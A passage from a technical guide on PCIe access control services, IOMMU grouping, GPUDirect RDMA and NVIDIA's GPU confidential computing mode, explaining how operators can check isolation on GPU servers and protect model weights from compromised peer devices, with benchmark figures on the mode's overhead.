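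They also keep other devices off the direct path, although this is mostly due to how NVIDIA arranged the hardware. The program accepts a root port in this layout only if it leads to one GPU, one Data Direct function and the bridges above them, and otherwise reports an error. A drive elsewhere in the server must go through the root complex to reach the GPU. On most GPU servers, however, several GPUs, cards and drives share a switch, and turning off request redirect above one card opens a path to all of them.

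A network card with malicious firmware could still steal model weights as described earlier, because that attack uses the direction that stays open. ACS works on whole ports and has no setting for address ranges, so it can't limit the card to the buffers that software registered for it. Source validation doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't require a false ID.

Data Direct is on by default for the card's physical functions but off for its virtual functions, which an operator might give to guests. An administrator has to enable it for each virtual function, which limits which guests can use the path. However, the card's own software enforces this limit, so it gives no protection against a compromised card.

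As with Linux's default settings, redirection protects little when the IOMMU is in pass-through mode.

### Limiting a port to one peer

Egress control could restrict the open path to one GPU on a switch that many devices share. Suppose an eight-port switch has its upstream port at number 0, the card at port 1, the GPU at port 2 and other devices at ports 3 to 7. The operator would set the following at port 1:

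- Request redirect and egress control are both on.
- The egress control vector is 11111000, or 0xF8, which restricts ports 3 to 7.

The card's requests to the GPU then go directly to it because the bit for port 2 is zero. The card's requests to the other five devices go up to the root complex. The GPU's port needs only ordinary request redirect.

Linux can't set this up, because `config_acs` can turn on egress control but writes only the control register, not the egress control vector. Wang's May 2026 version of the patches for newer ACS controls would extend the option to bits 7 to 12, but it doesn't write the vector either.

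Setting bit 5 through the boot option is therefore risky, because the empty vector opens every direct path from the port, even with request redirect on. The code that decides whether a port is isolated, which appears in one of Jason Gunthorpe's patches, checks only that the required controls are on. All four default controls would be on, so the code would treat the port as isolated. Linux could then put the card and a neighbouring GPU in separate groups, and VFIO would allow them to go to different customers.

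The switch must support egress control, which `lspci` shows as `EgressCtrl+` on the `ACSCap` line. An administrator could then use `setpci` to write the vector at offset 8 of the ACS registers before turning on bit 5. Linux would already have formed its IOMMU groups, and they wouldn't reflect the new path to the GPU. The operator would have to avoid assigning the two devices to different guests, and repeat the commands after every reboot.

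### How to check a server

An administrator can read the live settings with `sudo lspci -D -vvv | grep -E '^[0-9a-f]{4}:|ACSCtl'`. The shorter command in the vendors' guides, which searches only for `ACSCtl`, drops the addresses, so the administrator can't tell which port each line belongs to. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum whose four GPUs couldn't exchange data posted this line, in *Multi-GPU model inference failing with 4 A6000s*:

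`ACSCtl: SrcValid- TransBlk- ReqRedir- CmpltRedir- UpstreamFwd- EgressCtrl- DirectTrans-`

A plus means that the control is on and a minus that it is off. All seven are off here, so this port wasn't redirecting anything and the cause of the failure lay elsewhere. The fields run from bit 0 on the left to bit 6 on the right, which is the reverse of the order in a `config_acs` string. On a correctly configured Grace Blackwell server, the lines should show the following, provided the firmware left the other bits off:

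| Port | Fields with a plus | Register value |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge above the GPU | `SrcValid`, `ReqRedir`, `UpstreamFwd` | 0x15 |
| Bridge above Data Direct | `SrcValid`, `CmpltRedir`, `UpstreamFwd` | 0x19 |
| Root port | `ReqRedir`, `CmpltRedir`, `UpstreamFwd` | 0x1C |

The `SrcValid+` test in NVIDIA's and AMD's guides would be wrong about redirection at two of these three ports. The bridge above Data Direct shows `SrcValid+` but sends requests directly, and the root port shows `SrcValid-` but redirects them.

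To find out whether a device can reach its peers, an administrator can read the `ACSCtl` line for the port above it. `ReqRedir-` normally means that the device's requests go direct. With `ReqRedir+`, requests with translated addresses still go direct if the line also shows `DirectTrans+` and `TransBlk-`. If the line shows `EgressCtrl+`, whether the device can reach a peer depends on the egress control vector, which `setpci -s <port> ECAP_ACS+0x8.l` prints.

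Since the 2024 change, Linux has also logged a line such as "Configured ACS to 0x0015" at boot for each port that a boot option changes, which you can find with `sudo dmesg | grep ACS`. If this value differs from the one in `lspci`, something changed the port's ACS settings after start-up.

The command `find /sys/kernel/iommu_groups -type l` lists every device with its group number. If it prints nothing, no IOMMU driver is active. On Grace Blackwell, the GPU and its Data Direct function should be in the same group. Devices assigned to different guests should be in different groups. The `type` file in each group's directory contains `identity` if the group is in pass-through mode.

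On servers with NVIDIA GPUs and ConnectX cards, `rdma_topo check` does much of this automatically. It reads each port's live register, compares it with the setting it would choose, and prints `OK` or `FAIL`. For the bridge above Data Direct, a correct result includes `0011001 = xx110x1`. It then compares the groups. NVIDIA advises loading the devices' drivers first, because a device may not be in the right group until its driver loads. NVIDIA's *Combined memory and compute over a direct high-speed link*, a guide to connecting two DGX Station computers, requires a successful ACS check before any GPUDirect RDMA test, and its test script won't start without one.

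An `OK` from this program means that the server is ready for GPUDirect, not that it is isolated. On a bare-metal server with an ordinary shared switch, the program prints `OK` when the redirect controls above the GPUs and cards are off, and `FAIL` when a card and a GPU are in separate groups. To check isolation there, an operator has to read the `ACSCtl` lines and the groups directly.

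## Can the GPU itself refuse requests from other devices?

Recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs have a confidential computing mode in which the GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory. A request from a compromised network card should fail at the GPU, even if no switch or IOMMU stopped it. However, GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work in this mode on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. Newer PCIe standards could allow direct transfers in this mode, but the virtual machine would have to trust the network card.

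### How the mode closes the window

Confidential computing protects data from the people and software that run a machine. On the processor, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine by encrypting its private memory with keys that the host doesn't have. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode for GPUs requires one of these processor features, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Hopper H100 GPU.

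According to Microsoft, Hopper's predecessor, the A100, already had a feature that set aside a protected region of GPU memory and helped prevent the host and peer GPUs from reading it through the GPU's address windows.

The H100 has a similar region, and a firewall on the GPU blocks PCIe access to it. To test the firewall's effect on control registers, Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of BAR0, the register window, four bytes at a time. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA doesn't document what those locations do.

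They also found that the mode blocks access to protected memory through BAR2, a window the NVIDIA driver otherwise uses. They sent their requests from the host and don't report a separate BAR1 test, so the evidence for requests from a peer device is indirect. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the GPU must encrypt anything that enters or leaves it. That rules out an ordinary BAR1 read of protected memory by any device.

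In the earlier example, the switch would still deliver the network card's write to 0x2000_4000_0000, because the mode doesn't change the route, but the GPU would refuse to apply the write to protected memory. This protection doesn't depend on ACS settings, IOMMU groups or an accurate requester ID.

The firewall matters more here than encryption of the memory chips. Encryption would help against someone who probes the hardware, but it wouldn't stop a PCIe request that the GPU accepts, because the GPU would decrypt the data before returning it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the B100, a Blackwell GPU, as having encrypted memory, whereas Jain and colleagues describe the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell as unencrypted.

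### The encrypted route through host memory

Data still has to get in and out. When the GPU starts, the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on secret keys. The virtual machine can also ask the GPU for a signed report on its firmware and settings, and compare it with NVIDIA's reference values. This check is called attestation. It matters because the mode is only a setting, and a hostile host could leave it off. Model weights then reach the GPU as follows:

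1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights in private memory and adds an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any later change.
2. It copies the result to a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in host memory that the GPU can read.
3. One of the GPU's DMA engines reads the buffer over PCIe.
4. The engine checks the tag, decrypts the weights and stores them in protected memory.

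Data leaving the GPU takes the same steps in reverse. Both ends also count the messages, so the GPU rejects replayed ones. A compromised card that reads the staging buffer gets only encrypted data, and if it changes the buffer, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails with an error. It can't read the virtual machine's private memory either. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, TDX and SEV-SNP let devices access only pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared.

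The GPU also blocks any program that has used protected memory from accessing any other memory, so the program can't copy weights somewhere a peer could read them. When the GPU resets, it deletes the keys and wipes its memory before the memory becomes visible on PCIe again.

### What happens to GPUDirect

GPUDirect RDMA needs the access that the firewall blocks. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2025), and an NVIDIA operations guide lists it as unsupported (NVIDIA, 2025). In June 2026 it was still blocked on the B200 servers tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

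Data for another server therefore goes through the processor twice. The GPU encrypts it into a staging buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts it into private memory. Because the network card is untrusted, the virtual machine normally encrypts the data again and puts it in a second shared buffer, which the card reads. The receiving server does the same in reverse.

NVIDIA's lists don't include GPUDirect Storage, but it needs the same access to BAR1, so a drive shouldn't be able to write to protected memory either. The weights would then have to take the ordinary route through host memory, where the processor can at least check them.

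Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the performance overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each workload with the GPU mode and TDX both on, then with both off.

| Test | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from host memory to one GPU | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Start one piece of work on the GPU | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Answer requests with a 9-billion-parameter model on one GPU, unmodified vLLM | 1,772 tokens/s | 1,179 tokens/s |
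| Answer requests with a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, tuned software | 2,582 tokens/s | 2,510 tokens/s |
| One training step of a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 13.95 s | 15.8 s |

Protection slows copies the most. Another test reached about 10 GB/s with protection on, and the difference from 3.5 GB/s is unexplained. Only one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so extra threads don't help, and copies to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s with 16 threads.

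At 10 GB/s, loading 144 GB of weights onto one GPU would take about 14 seconds instead of three, which hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for days. The slowdown in the third row instead arose because vLLM started about 185 separate pieces of work for each step, and each took about 12 microseconds longer, adding more than 2 milliseconds per step. Bundling that work and moving some copies into the background cut the loss on a single GPU to under 1%.

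With several GPUs, most of the remaining overhead comes from encrypting NVLink traffic. The overhead was about 3% for long answers on eight GPUs but 14% for short ones, and 10–13% for most training runs.

All of these tests used a single server. Traffic between servers would also have to cross the encrypted path. At 10 GB/s, each GPU could send at most 80 Gb/s, a fifth of what a 400 Gb/s network card can carry and close to the 85 Gb/s that Yan measured with ACS on. The mode is therefore much better suited to a model that fits on one server than to training across many servers.

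### Which GPUs allow direct transfers

| Generation | Confidential computing | Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | GPUDirect RDMA in this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One GPU per virtual machine, or all eight in one | Unencrypted | Not supported |
| Blackwell (B200) | One GPU per virtual machine, or up to eight in one | Encrypted | Blocked as of June 2026 |
| Rubin | Up to a whole rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA's marketing | No public confirmation |

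Hopper's eight-GPU mode also rules out transfers between GPUs over PCIe, so the GPUs can only exchange data over NVLink. A network card on a PCIe switch can't intercept NVLink traffic, but someone with access to the NVLink hardware might be able to.

Blackwell is the first GPU generation with hardware for the new PCIe standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it can work without staging buffers if the processor, firmware and driver all support this. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that this support had not yet shipped for the software and hardware they tested.

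The position on Rubin is less clear. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) still described confidential computing on Rubin as a future feature. NVIDIA now lists Rubin alongside the older generations on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page and promises speeds close to those of unencrypted systems across a rack. NVIDIA also says the rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. Neither page mentions GPUDirect RDMA. An operator who needs direct transfers to other racks would have to ask NVIDIA whether they work or test them.

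### Trusting a device over PCIe

Two standards from PCI-SIG would let a device work directly with a confidential virtual machine. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the contents of PCIe packets and adds an authentication tag. If the packets cross a switch, their headers stay readable so that the switch can route them. A malicious switch could still drop packets, but it couldn't read the data or alter a packet without being detected.

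IDE protects the link but doesn't establish whether the device deserves trust. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) handles that part. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area in which a confidential virtual machine runs. The process has four main steps:

1. Trusted firmware on the processor gets the device's certificates and firmware measurements and sets up the IDE keys.
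2. The firmware tells the device to lock its configuration, including the addresses of its BARs.
3. The device returns a report on the locked configuration, and the virtual machine checks it along with the measurements.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the device can start reading and writing private memory directly.

Locking stops the host from changing the device after the check. If the host moved a BAR, for instance, the device would enter an error state and stop working with the virtual machine's confidential data.

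AMD's implementation is SEV-TIO. According to *CAPIO* (Doku, Laughton and colleagues, 2025), it lets a virtual machine share encrypted memory directly with trusted devices, without staging buffers. It assigns a device, or one of its virtual functions, to a whole virtual machine rather than to a single program. Intel's counterpart is TDX Connect. Both companies published specifications in 2023.

Removing the staging buffer between the processor and the GPU speeds up copies from host memory, but GPUDirect RDMA needs a trusted path between the GPU and the network card. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become possible where the platform supports TDISP for both devices. The TDISP standard includes messages for setting up an encrypted stream directly between two devices, but NVIDIA's white paper doesn't say whether its GPUs support them.

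The white paper requires any switch between the processor and the GPU to pass IDE traffic through, so an older switch could rule out TDISP even if the devices at both ends support it. The paper doesn't cover ACS. Because the switch still reads the address in the header, request redirect would presumably still send a card's encrypted request up to the root complex. An operator would then also need to change the ACS settings to open the direct path, where IDE would protect the data.

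### What the mode leaves exposed

Today's mode doesn't trust the network card, so its protection doesn't depend on the card's firmware. TDISP would change that, because once a virtual machine accepts a card, the card can read any memory the virtual machine has opened to it, possibly including GPU memory. Attestation should reveal altered firmware if the measurements cover it, but not an undiscovered flaw in genuine firmware, which an attacker could exploit after the check. The IOMMU and the GPU could still limit the card to certain regions, but weights in those regions would be as exposed as they are with GPUDirect now.

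Gu and colleagues also found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the commands they exchange but leave some bookkeeping readable in shared memory, including the pointers to the next command. An attacker who can write to that memory might reorder, repeat or skip commands, and so might a network card if the virtual machine's IOMMU mappings let it reach those pages. The time some transfers take is also a clue to their size. None of this reveals the weights. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA.

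The mode doesn't guarantee availability. A compromised card can still flood the links with requests or disrupt the switch, and the host can cut the GPU's power. NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial-of-service attacks by the host and sophisticated physical attacks.

The protection also depends on the security of the components behind it. Someone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine can use the GPU as its owner would, and researchers have found several flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, point out that this kind of security relies on trusting the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously. Most of NVIDIA's firmware for the mode is closed, so independent researchers can test it only from the outside.

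The largest gap is servers that don't use the mode. It needs a recent processor and a confidential virtual machine, so it doesn't cover the bare-metal servers on which vendors recommend turning ACS off. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers software, every GPU in a server must use the mode, so an operator can't protect one GPU and keep GPUDirect RDMA on the rest. On a server that trains a model together with hundreds of others, the operator currently has to choose between this protection and full network speed.
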